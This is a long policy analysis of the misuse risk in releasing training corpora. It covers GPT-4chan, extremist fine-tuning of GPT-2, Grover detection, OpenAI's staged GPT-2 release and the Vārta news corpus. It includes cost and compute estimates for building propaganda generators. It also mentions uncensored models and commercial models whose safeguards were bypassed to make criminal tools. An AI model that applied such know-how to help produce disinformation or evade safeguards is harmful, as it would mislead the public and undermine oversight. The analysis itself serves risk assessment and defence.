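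Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ without disclosing that a machine had written it. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher estimated was more than 10% of the board's posts that day. That share is plausible, since Papasavva and colleagues had counted an average of about 112,000 posts a day. Over several days, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts. Users became suspicious because of the volume, and because a single poster, apparently in the Seychelles, kept appearing in different threads.

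On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also released the trained model on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, along with code for running it and a page where anyone could try it, but he withheld the code for the bots. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, used that page to test the model with four harmless tweets. She reported, as KCramer, that three of the four produced offensive or conspiratorial replies, in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page.

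Many AI researchers condemned the experiment. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor who studies the safety of medical AI, argued that no ethics board would have approved exposing forum users, some of them probably teenagers, to machine-written abuse without their consent. Later that month two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement against the deployment. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Papasavva and Zannettou, whose corpus Kilcher had used. The signatories accepted that researchers might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected to how Kilcher had used his model.

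Kilcher called the project a prank. He asked critics for one concrete case of harm that GPT-4chan had caused but GPT-2 or GPT-J could not have. He also said that posts in the board's usual style would hardly affect people who already read it, and told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target and therefore unsuitable for organized harassment.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published a long account of the affair that disputed the first argument. It accepted that GPT-J could become a hate speech generator, but replied that someone had to do the work first, and Kilcher had now done it for everyone. This reply is convincing about the effort involved. However, nobody in the debate pointed to a hate campaign that had used the model, and the posts on /pol/ are little evidence of what it would do on a forum where such language is unusual.

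### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face at first kept the model online but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He defended hosting the model because its documentation contained clear warnings and because researchers could use it to study the effects of such data.

He also cited GPT-4chan's slightly higher score than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient found this unpersuasive because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning GPT-J on meaningless text might have improved its score too.

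Users objected that the real danger was that people could download the model and generate abuse in bulk. Hugging Face then rushed to release a gating feature, which requires users to accept conditions before they download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. Kilcher had contacted the company before the model's release, but the feature was not ready then. Soon after gating the model, Hugging Face blocked access to it altogether.

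By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times. One user had put a copy on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same Hugging Face discussion. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that models are unusually hard for platforms to moderate because they can contain objectionable content and also work as open-ended tools. Hugging Face had to judge GPT-4chan both as content and as a tool within days.

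Removing the model did not prevent others from repeating the process with different data. Another developer later announced two models, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, in the Hugging Face post *GPT4chan Series Release*. They were fine-tuned from newer open-weight models on 4chan posts mostly from 2023. The dataset leaves out /pol/. The developer wanted an amusing chatbot and complained that GPT-4chan had gone a long time without a serious successor, which suggests that few people were eager to build one openly.

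### Extremist text and GPT-2

A small corpus can be enough to train a generator of extremist text. Solaiman and colleagues reported that in 2019 researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four small collections covering white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. The researchers assembled the collections by hand from manifestos, speeches, magazines and books. The last two collections contain extremist propaganda that is not necessarily hate speech.

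They generated about 50 texts from each of the four models, all starting with the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. To check whether the texts matched the ideology of the model that produced them, they identified the most distinctive words in each model's output and used software to sort the texts by topic. The models quickly adopted the vocabulary of their sources, and the texts separated fairly well by ideology.

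The models also made mistakes. The white supremacist model wrote a passage attacking Christianity before returning to its usual themes. The researchers traced this to a manifesto whose author sets out arguments against Christianity to refute them. GPT-2 had learned both sides of the argument but not which one the author held. One sample from the anarchist model was a sober discussion of income inequality in different countries.

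Generated text that matches the vocabulary of its training corpus won't necessarily recruit anyone. Solaiman and colleagues say that fine-tuning on narrow datasets made GPT-2's text seem more human, but the survey of readers described in the Middlebury report was still only planned. OpenAI monitored public forums where people might discuss misusing GPT-2. It found some discussion but no direct misuse, and acknowledged that it could easily miss the work of a government or another skilled group.

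Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. When the Middlebury researchers tested the detector built into Grover, the news generator, its accuracy dropped sharply on the fine-tuned models' output. But it still almost never misclassified human writing as machine-written, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect a language model. The sample was small, and the detector had not been trained on text from these models.

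### What the corpora contributed

GPT-4chan is the clearest case of a published corpus being used to make a hate speech generator, but the model's abilities came only partly from that corpus. Kilcher made it by further training GPT-J, which had already learned English grammar and a great deal about the world from a much larger body of text. The /pol/ posts added the board's slang, targets and tone. *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, describes a publicly available model trained on a publicly available dataset. Kilcher did not test a model trained on /pol/ alone, so his experiment can't show that the corpus would have been enough by itself.

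The case is therefore good evidence about releasing concentrated hateful text when capable open-weight models are available, but much weaker evidence about releasing a general corpus such as Vārta. The pretraining results of Li and colleagues are more relevant there, because their models learned everything from the mixture. The results show that the share of 4chan text in a corpus affects how toxic a model is before any countermeasure. But Li and colleagues added the 4chan posts deliberately, and a corpus of edited news would probably contain much less such text.

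The Middlebury experiment provides evidence about fine-tuning but very little about releasing corpora, because the researchers compiled their own texts. Someone with a particular ideology in mind could do the same without waiting for a dataset. Controlled sharing of extremist collections may keep researchers from providing a ready-made dataset, but it can't remove manifestos that are already circulating.

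Even a small collection soon became less necessary. The centre's follow-up, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), found that GPT-3 could write ideologically consistent extremist text from a few examples in the prompt, without a large corpus or hours of fine-tuning. Unlike a fine-tuned GPT-2, which was limited to one ideology, GPT-3 could switch between ideologies. It could also write antisemitic text in Russian from English prompts. Its output included detailed information about particular extremist groups and their jargon, presumably learned from the general web text in its pretraining corpus.

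## What one more released corpus adds for misusers and for defenders

If a general-purpose model can write extremist text from a few examples in a prompt, keeping one more corpus off the internet may prevent very little. Policy researchers call the quantity at stake marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

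Vārta's ethics statement warns that someone could use the corpus to build a generator of fake news. This is true, but the warning leaves out the other corpora, open-weight models and commercial chatbots that the same person could already use.

Misusers will normally take the cheapest route to the text they want, counting time, skill and the danger of getting caught as well as money. If their best existing route costs C₀ and the route through the new corpus costs C₁, the release saves them

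max(0, C₀ − C₁)

This is zero whenever an existing tool does the job for less.

### From model weights to corpora

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, applied the idea to open-weight models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from models whose weights stay private, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that are already public. On that basis, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It added that releasing an unsafe model isn't wise just because another one already exists.

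*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks the comparison into six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, the ease of building new defences, and the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The one on disinformation covered neither existing defences nor evidence of added risk.

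Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, which attackers could already run with older tools. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because people can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools.

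The NTIA report and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues are both about model weights, and NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a cutoff about 25 times the size of Vārta-T5. Some of their reasoning also applies to corpora. As with weights, a publisher can't recall copies of a corpus or see what people do with them.

Misusers can often replace a corpus with other text in the same language and style. NTIA observed that adapting an existing model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and expected the gap to widen. An assessment of a corpus therefore has to compare it with other available text and with finished models that make the corpus unnecessary.

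The marginal test can miss cumulative risk, which matters for corpora because so many are released. If every publisher compares a new release only with what is already public, each release in a long series can look harmless even though together they make misuse much easier. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't anticipate unknown risks and doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

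### What it costs to train a generator

Zellers and colleagues put the cost of obtaining the data for RealNews from Common Crawl at $10,000 in cloud computing. Training the largest Grover model took two weeks on 256 processor cores and cost about $25,000, at $0.30 per core-hour. A free copy of RealNews would therefore have saved an imitator $10,000 of the $35,000 total, or 29%, excluding wages.

Training has since become far cheaper. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an estimate from the researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, in 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The tests are weak evidence of whether the model could write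 convincing news articles, but most models of that size are now affordable to train.

If a news corpus still cost $10,000 to assemble and training now cost $73, the corpus would account for more than 99% of the total, compared with 29% for Grover in 2019. A free corpus would therefore save a misuser a much larger share of the budget, but only if no other free corpus would serve. For English there are several, including C4 and FineWeb.

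A similar estimate is possible for Vārta. A standard approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For one pass over Vārta's 9 billion tokens with a model the size of Vārta-T5, this gives

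C = 6 × 395,000,000 × 9,000,000,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A single H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, would finish one pass in just under 15 hours. At $3 an hour, the rental price that Karpathy's figures imply, the pass would cost about $44. At half the speed, it would cost about $89.

Aralikatte and colleagues trained for much longer. Their run lasted 11 days on eight cores of the type Zellers and colleagues used, and processed enough text for as many as 29 passes. At Grover's price per core-hour, the run would have cost about $630. None of these figures includes failed attempts or the time of someone who knows how to set up the training.

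For the same money, a misuser could get better results by fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 news articles of 500 tokens each takes 6 × 8,000,000,000 × 5,000,000, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Under the same assumptions, that takes ten minutes of processor time and costs 50 cents. The fine-tuned model would write far better than a 395-million-parameter model trained on Vārta alone. Someone could also collect 10,000 articles, about 0.02% of Vārta, from news websites without a released corpus.

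In English and other widely used languages, pretraining a model on a new corpus is an expensive way to get a poor text generator. The corpus might still save a misuser some work by supplying text for fine-tuning.

### What influence operations have used

CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that pose as local news outlets, comes close to the misuse that Vārta's ethics statement describes. The security company Recorded Future (2025) concluded that CopyCop's operators very likely run uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. They use the model to rewrite articles from real news organizations and publish fabricated "investigations" alongside the rewrites. One site's false report of a planned Russian attack on Ukraine still ended with the model's note about how it had approached "this rewrite."

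John Mark Dougan, who runs CopyCop, has also said he wants a news corpus. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training "from the Russian perspective." He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to articles so that he could fine-tune Western models.

This is evidence that a propagandist can find a collection of news articles useful. But Dougan wanted to adapt an existing model, and he wanted articles with a particular slant, which a general news corpus would not provide. Money was not an obvious obstacle to training from scratch either, since Russian military intelligence pays for his servers, according to the US Treasury.

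CopyCop uses an uncensored model. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's articles contain failed attempts to produce text in the format the operators needed. A better uncensored model would help the operators, but a small model pretrained on a news corpus would probably follow instructions even less reliably.

Other operations have used commercial chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an account, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who seems not to exist. Another operation used ChatGPT to write text in Argentinian Spanish defending a Russian accused of leading a cult.

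A third user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

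Even operators with access to such models don't always use them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that wrote posts with ChatGPT although OpenAI doesn't offer it there. Some operations barely need a text generator. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles examined on the website of a supposed research institute had been copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site on social media.

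Google's evidence is similar. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that influence operations used Google's Gemini model for research, writing and translation, but that it gave them no breakthrough capabilities. The May edition (2026) reached the same conclusion. In both cases, Google had not found the operators' Gemini-assisted articles in circulation.

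Criminals who advertise their own language models tend to rely on other people's. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service marketed as an independent model, used commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. According to The Record's *“WormGPT” for sale on dark web in 2025*, the original WormGPT of 2023 ran on an open model from EleutherAI, and some later tools were built on Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. People have also published many open-weight models modified to weaken their safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 online repositories of such models and found that they complied with unsafe requests far more often than the originals.

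None of these reports describes a malicious generator pretrained from scratch on a released corpus. This is limited evidence, because OpenAI and Google mostly see what people do with their own products. OpenAI learned about the locally run Chinese models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit reports that mentioned them. A group that trained its own model and kept quiet about it could easily escape notice. Still, the operations that investigators uncovered had several convenient ways to get text and did not pretrain their own models.

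The reports also suggest that these operations seldom lacked text. In one Russian case from OpenAI's February report, a single prompt produced seven posts, six of which appeared on X from different accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI.

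Low reach was common but not universal. The Godsin articles got into established news outlets, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* calls the CopyCop network's impact significant compared with other Russian operations. Better or cheaper text could matter more to an operation that already has a way to reach readers.

### Languages with few corpora

The best argument for concern about a new corpus applies to languages in which misusers have few alternatives. Existing models may write such a language badly, and there may be no other large body of clean text to improve them with. If social media companies also have few moderators and poor classifiers for the language, a text generator in that language could do more damage than another one in English.

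Results from Vārta support part of this argument. Aralikatte and colleagues compared headlines generated by Vārta-T5 with those generated by mT5, the multilingual model described earlier. mT5's pretraining had not included Assamese, Bhojpuri or Oriya. The table gives ROUGE-L scores after both models had the same further training on headlines.

| Language | Articles in Vārta | mT5 | Vārta-T5 | Gain |
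|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,271,226 | 42.06 | 43.87 | 1.81 |
| Hindi | 14,440,160 | 37.25 | 40.29 | 3.04 |
| Bhojpuri | 1,556 | 36.15 | 39.17 | 3.02 |
| Assamese | 87,458 | 36.14 | 41.21 | 5.07 |
| Oriya | 1,092,984 | 33.08 | 40.56 | 7.48 |

Oriya and Assamese gained the most of the 15 languages, and English gained less than any other except Malayalam. The test articles, like the training data, came from Vārta, which favoured Vārta-T5, but the model also beat mT5 on BBC articles in ten languages. So a new corpus can add more where existing models have seen little or none of the language.

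However, the same corpus may contain too little text in those languages to train a generator on its own. Vārta's Bhojpuri articles contain about 700,000 words, and its Oriya articles about 235 million. If each word counts as one token, the Oriya text would suit a model of only about 12 million parameters, by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Vārta-T5 did well because it was trained on 15 languages together, many of them related. A misuser would also have to combine languages or, more plausibly, fine-tune a larger multilingual model.

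Vārta was not the only source of Indic text either. IndicCorp v2, an earlier collection, has 20.9 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Vārta. In the Vārta paper, a model trained on Vārta to analyse text did better than one trained on IndicCorp v2 in three of nine tasks. Without Vārta, a misuser could have used a larger corpus of broadly similar value, though perhaps with less news in the required style. For Somali, Dahir built SomaliWeb from public collections, so its release mainly saves people the work of cleaning them.

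The argument for concern depends mainly on how well current models write these languages. The comparison with mT5 can't show this, because mT5 is old and fairly small. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, and the gap for Oriya has probably narrowed. The reader experiments by Williams and colleagues were about British elections, so they don't show how an Oriya or Somali speaker would judge a generated article.

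Some evidence suggests that misusers already manage without specialized corpora. According to Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites*, the network has begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. This shows that CopyCop finds its tools usable in those languages, but not that the articles read naturally. All three languages also have far more speakers and online text than many others.

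A publisher could test the concern fairly cheaply before release. Native speakers could rate news articles written by a leading open-weight model, by that model fine-tuned on existing text, and by that model fine-tuned on the new corpus. A large improvement only with the new corpus would be evidence that releasing it adds risk. If readers already found the original model's articles natural, the corpus would add little.

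Defenders in these languages also have few alternatives. Aralikatte and colleagues trained a second model, Vārta-BERT, of a kind used to classify text. On eight of nine tasks, it did better than a model trained on IndicCorp v1, a corpus about the same size as Vārta. A moderation team could fine-tune such a model to recognize hate speech in Tamil or Oriya. Withholding the corpus could therefore leave a language without good classifiers while propagandists kept using general-purpose text generators.

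### Detecting machine-written news

Zellers and colleagues argued that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself. Used as a detector, it distinguished Grover's articles from human-written ones with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the next best detector, Google's BERT-Large, and 50% for guessing.

The researchers had 10,000 articles written by Grover and 10,000 human-written articles from April 2019. They trained each detector on 5,000 of each kind and kept most of the rest for testing. To make a detector from Grover, they took a copy saved after 700,000 of its 800,000 training steps, which was almost identical to the generator, and trained it further to label articles as human or machine.

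The largest Grover was also more than four times the size of BERT-Large. Grover's advantage shrinks when the detectors are similar in size. The middle-sized Grover reached 80.8%, while a GPT-2 model with the same architecture and number of parameters reached 70.1%. That gap of almost 11 points is the best indication of how much pretraining on RealNews helped detection, though the middle-sized Grover also resembled the generator in how it handled headlines and other fields.

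Part of Grover's advantage comes from how text generators choose their words. To avoid odd word choices, Grover considers only the most probable next tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold p, and ignores the rest. People sometimes choose an improbable word. If each human token has a probability p of falling in Grover's permitted group, the probability that all n tokens of an article do so is

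pⁿ

With p = 0.96 and n = 500, this is about one in 700 million, so an article with no improbable tokens is almost certainly Grover's. But another model ranks tokens differently and can't identify exactly which ones are missing, which may be why BERT did worse.

The detector needed many examples. When Zellers and colleagues trained it on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, along with thousands from a smaller version, its accuracy dropped to about 78%. Without the smaller version's articles, its accuracy was close to chance. A platform facing a new propaganda site might have only a few dozen articles to train on.

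Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how useful a detector would be on real news. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that the detector misclassifies 8% of each kind. It flags 92 of the machine-written articles but also 792 human ones, so only about a tenth of its flags are correct. Even a correct flag shows only that a machine wrote the article, and the article could still be true.

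These conditions seldom hold for current models. The leading companies keep their weights private, so an outside defender can't build a detector from a near-copy of the generator. Defenders can do so for open-weight models, but misusers can fine-tune those models, and the Middlebury researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-2 sharply reduced the accuracy of Grover's detector. Grover's accuracy also fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector, and today's generators are far larger than any model a platform could afford to run on every post.

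Investigators of recent operations have relied on other clues, none of which required a news corpus. OpenAI matched published articles with text in its own records, and looked up where the administrators of supposedly African or Argentinian Facebook pages were located. Some operators had removed the long dashes typical of ChatGPT, which left one article garbled. Recorded Future found phrases that CopyCop's model had left in its articles.

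The defensive case for releasing corpora is therefore weaker now than it was for RealNews in 2019. However, Zellers and colleagues assumed that defenders have unlimited access to real news, since a detector must learn what human journalism looks like. An open news corpus gives every research group real news it can use and compare. In languages with little news text, it might be impossible to build a detector without such a corpus.

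### Research that needs open corpora

Some research is impossible without a model's training text, even for people who have the weights. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of bias, where researchers have to compare a model's output with its training text to find out whether the model exaggerates a prejudice or merely repeats it. Researchers also need the corpus to check whether test questions appeared in it, because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

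Research on hate speech depends on open corpora in the same way. The studies by Gehman and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which can help developers make models less toxic, required access to the training text.

NTIA applies the same marginal test to benefits as to risks, so a corpus that merely duplicates others adds little for researchers too. But someone investigating why a particular model produces slurs needs the text that model was trained on, whereas a propagandist can use any large body of news in the right language, or none at all. Publishing the corpus behind an existing model can therefore have large benefits for research while giving misusers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

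The balance is different for a collection such as the /pol/ corpus, which saved both Kilcher and researchers the work of collecting posts that 4chan soon deletes.

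## Withholding a corpus or publishing only the means to rebuild it

A research group that thinks its corpus is too dangerous to publish can keep it private, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale." It withheld the training corpus, WebText, along with the training code and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it.

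OpenAI gave a single reason for withholding all three things, and it was not specific to the text. It also described how it had built the corpus by following links from Reddit, keeping only those with a score of at least 3 from users' votes, which it took as a rough sign that people found a page worth reading. This produced 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its results, but argued that withholding would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May 2019 it released a larger model, a sample of WebText, and a collection of GPT-2's output to help researchers study detection and bias. The WebText sample had about 260,000 documents, roughly 3% of the corpus.

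### How two students rebuilt WebText

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. In August 2019 they published a copy of the corpus, called OpenWebText, and a model trained to match the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, describe how they rebuilt the text:

1. They took all links with more than three upvotes from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts.
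2. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also removed Wikipedia, because many tests of language models draw on it.
3. They extracted the text from each web page with one program and used another to keep only English.
4. They split each document into 5-grams, which are overlapping sequences of five units, and removed documents whose similarity to another was above 0.5.
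5. They removed documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

The usual measure of similarity for the fourth step compares the sets of 5-grams in two documents, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of 5-grams the two documents share, divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in both combined. Two equally long articles score above 0.5 if they share more than two-thirds of their 5-grams, as two newspapers' versions of the same agency report might.

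The students had to guess at some of these settings because OpenAI had published few details of its cleaning and did not answer their questions. The WebText sample later showed that OpenAI had kept documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024. Despite these differences, the students' model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test sets. The students also saved some work by starting from web-scraping code that someone else had published.

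Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that training the model cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided free. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, reports that the students used about $500,000 worth of computing in total to train ten models, and that the first turned out best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have trained one for under $10,000. He thought Google had helped because it wanted researchers to train large models on its processors.

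In an earlier, less successful attempt, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had put in about 200 hours of work and used free Google computing worth about $43,000, but his model was much weaker than he had thought. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that Leahy had done nearly everything right but had trained on too little text and had probably chosen some settings badly. The missing corpus therefore slowed down a student working alone, but Zellers thought another month and more money for downloading articles would have produced far better results.

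### The argument for publishing

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce. They reasoned that if two beginners could reproduce it, many other people could too. They also argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

The first argument is convincing about the corpus, since the students rebuilt it from public links with ordinary software. It is less convincing about the model, because few people in 2019 could get half a million dollars' worth of free computing, though training has since become much cheaper.

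The second argument depends on how well detection works. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it also released a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. OpenAI considered this too inaccurate to use alone, and acknowledged that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it. OpenAI had trained the detector to distinguish GPT-2's output from WebText, so in this case access to the original corpus helped the defenders.

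Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had raised a different objection the day after OpenAI's announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that reproducing the model would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. That would stop small organizations but not the actor he thought most likely to misuse the model, a foreign government trying to influence an election. Withholding the model would also leave the people targeted by such a campaign with fewer tools to resist it. But Howard thought releasing the model would lead to misuse sooner, and said he did not know which choice was better.

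### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. Several companies held back their own large models during this time. One was AI21, an Israeli company that thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated but respected OpenAI's caution.

Leahy also decided not to publish. OpenAI staff told him more about possible misuse but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued that the model itself would do little harm, but that withholding it would help establish a habit of caution before researchers built more dangerous systems. This argument changed Leahy's mind at once.

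The delay also gave researchers, including those behind the Cornell reader surveys and the Middlebury extremism experiments, time to study the model. But OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners in its six-month report, and most other researchers had to wait for the public releases. The Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models after failing to get the access they needed. In Shevlane's view, restricting research access so tightly weakened OpenAI's strategy because it encouraged the copying that OpenAI was trying to delay.

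When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had seen no working code for either. It added that determined groups could build such models without its help.

This finding can't show whether the delay worked. The delay may have prevented misuse, or few people may have wanted to misuse the model. The students' model had been freely available for more than two months by then, which gives some support to the second explanation. Still, two months is a short time to organize a campaign, and a careful operation could have gone unnoticed.

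The November release included the weights and code but not the full WebText corpus. Keeping the corpus private could no longer do much to prevent misuse, because anyone could download the trained model and OpenWebText, a close copy of its training text. Gehman and colleagues soon drew the prompts for their toxicity tests from OpenWebText.

### Publishing links instead of text

Some corpus makers publish a list of web addresses and a program to download the pages. Aralikatte and colleagues chose this method for Vārta because of their sources' restrictions, not to prevent misuse, and described it as a standard way of sharing such data.

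Their licence terms don't address misuse either, and are inconsistent. The ethics statement places the list of links under CC-BY, which permits any use as long as the user gives credit, but also dedicates it to the public domain, which would remove that condition. The paper's datasheet names CC-0, a public domain dedication. The terms cover only the list, and the publishers keep their rights in the articles.

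To rebuild Vārta, a user runs the script, which visits each address and extracts the article. The result may differ from the original corpus because some pages will have disappeared and publishers may have revised others. Aralikatte and colleagues had kept only the latest version of each article, removing about 7.2 million outdated ones.

According to the datasheet, links to archived copies on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, will keep the articles available. However, Hugging Face's *varta-urls* page lists only fields for an identifier, a language code and links to the article on DailyHunt and the publisher's site, with no archive link. Users can look up an address in the archive themselves, but some pages may not be there.

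### What a misuser has to do

The time needed to rebuild part of a corpus is roughly

t = n / (s × r)

where n is the number of articles wanted, s the share of links that still work and r the number of pages the program requests per second. Suppose that all of Vārta's links work and a program requests 10 pages a second. Downloading all 41.8 million articles would then take about 48 days. But someone who wanted 10,000 articles to fine-tune an existing model would need only 33 minutes, even if half the links were dead.

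Publishing only links therefore hinders researchers more than propagandists. Researchers comparing their results need the same articles, and two groups that rebuild the corpus a year apart may get different ones. A propagandist only needs enough news in the right language and style, and can ignore missing pages.

Publishing links leaves website operators some control. DailyHunt could block or slow down a program that requests too many pages, and a publisher that withdraws a defamatory article can keep it out of later copies, unless an archive still has it. This protects publishers and the people they write about, but it does little against misuse, because the operators can't tell what a visitor plans to do with the text.

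Vārta's full text also appears to have been online since October 2023, when the first author's account uploaded version 1.0 of the dataset to Hugging Face, according to the site's upload history. The *varta* page there lists each article's headline and main body among the fields, and the file sizes fit this description. The English test file is 30.7 megabytes for 10,000 articles, or about 3,000 characters each, which is close to what an average English article in Vārta would need. A list of links would be much smaller. Someone who wanted to misuse the corpus would therefore no longer need the rebuilding script.

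### Text that others can't easily collect

Withholding a corpus of general web text does little to prevent misuse because other people can collect the same pages. Zellers and colleagues built RealNews from Common Crawl, which others can also use. For Indian languages, users can download Sangraha, which has 251 billion tokens in 22 languages according to its Hugging Face page, about 28 times the size of Vārta. Part of Sangraha comes from earlier corpora and large-scale translation, so it may be less useful for imitating Indian journalism. But it is so large that withholding Vārta today probably wouldn't leave a misuser without text.

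Withholding a corpus could protect text that exists in only a few places. This is partly true of the /pol/ corpus, because 4chan deletes its threads. If Papasavva and colleagues had kept their collection private, Kilcher would have needed another archive or months of collecting new posts. That would have delayed him but not stopped him from building a similar model. Withholding gives more lasting protection to posts from a closed forum or an extremist group's unpublished training material, as long as nobody leaks a copy.

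Researchers can also create sensitive text themselves. Some of the reader experiments described earlier produced false articles and ratings of how credible people found them. A large collection of these rated articles could help someone train a model to write more convincing falsehoods, and a web crawl would not supply the ratings. The researchers could publish their methods and average results but keep the most persuasive articles private or share them only with approved researchers.

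Companies also train models on text outside public crawls. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists licensed archives, data from users of the companies' products, text written by paid workers and text generated by other models. Outsiders can't easily rebuild such a corpus, so withholding it is an effective way to keep it from them. But a company's reason for withholding it may have nothing to do with hate speech or fabricated news. Customers' conversations, for example, are sensitive mainly because of privacy.

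### What leading developers disclose

Most leading AI companies reveal little about their training corpora. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 measures of transparency. Two of these measures are whether anyone outside the company has direct access to the training data, and whether the company describes the data in enough detail for others to replicate it. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about it.

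The average score across all 100 measures fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of this drop may reflect changes in the test and in the companies scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new measures and made several others stricter. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

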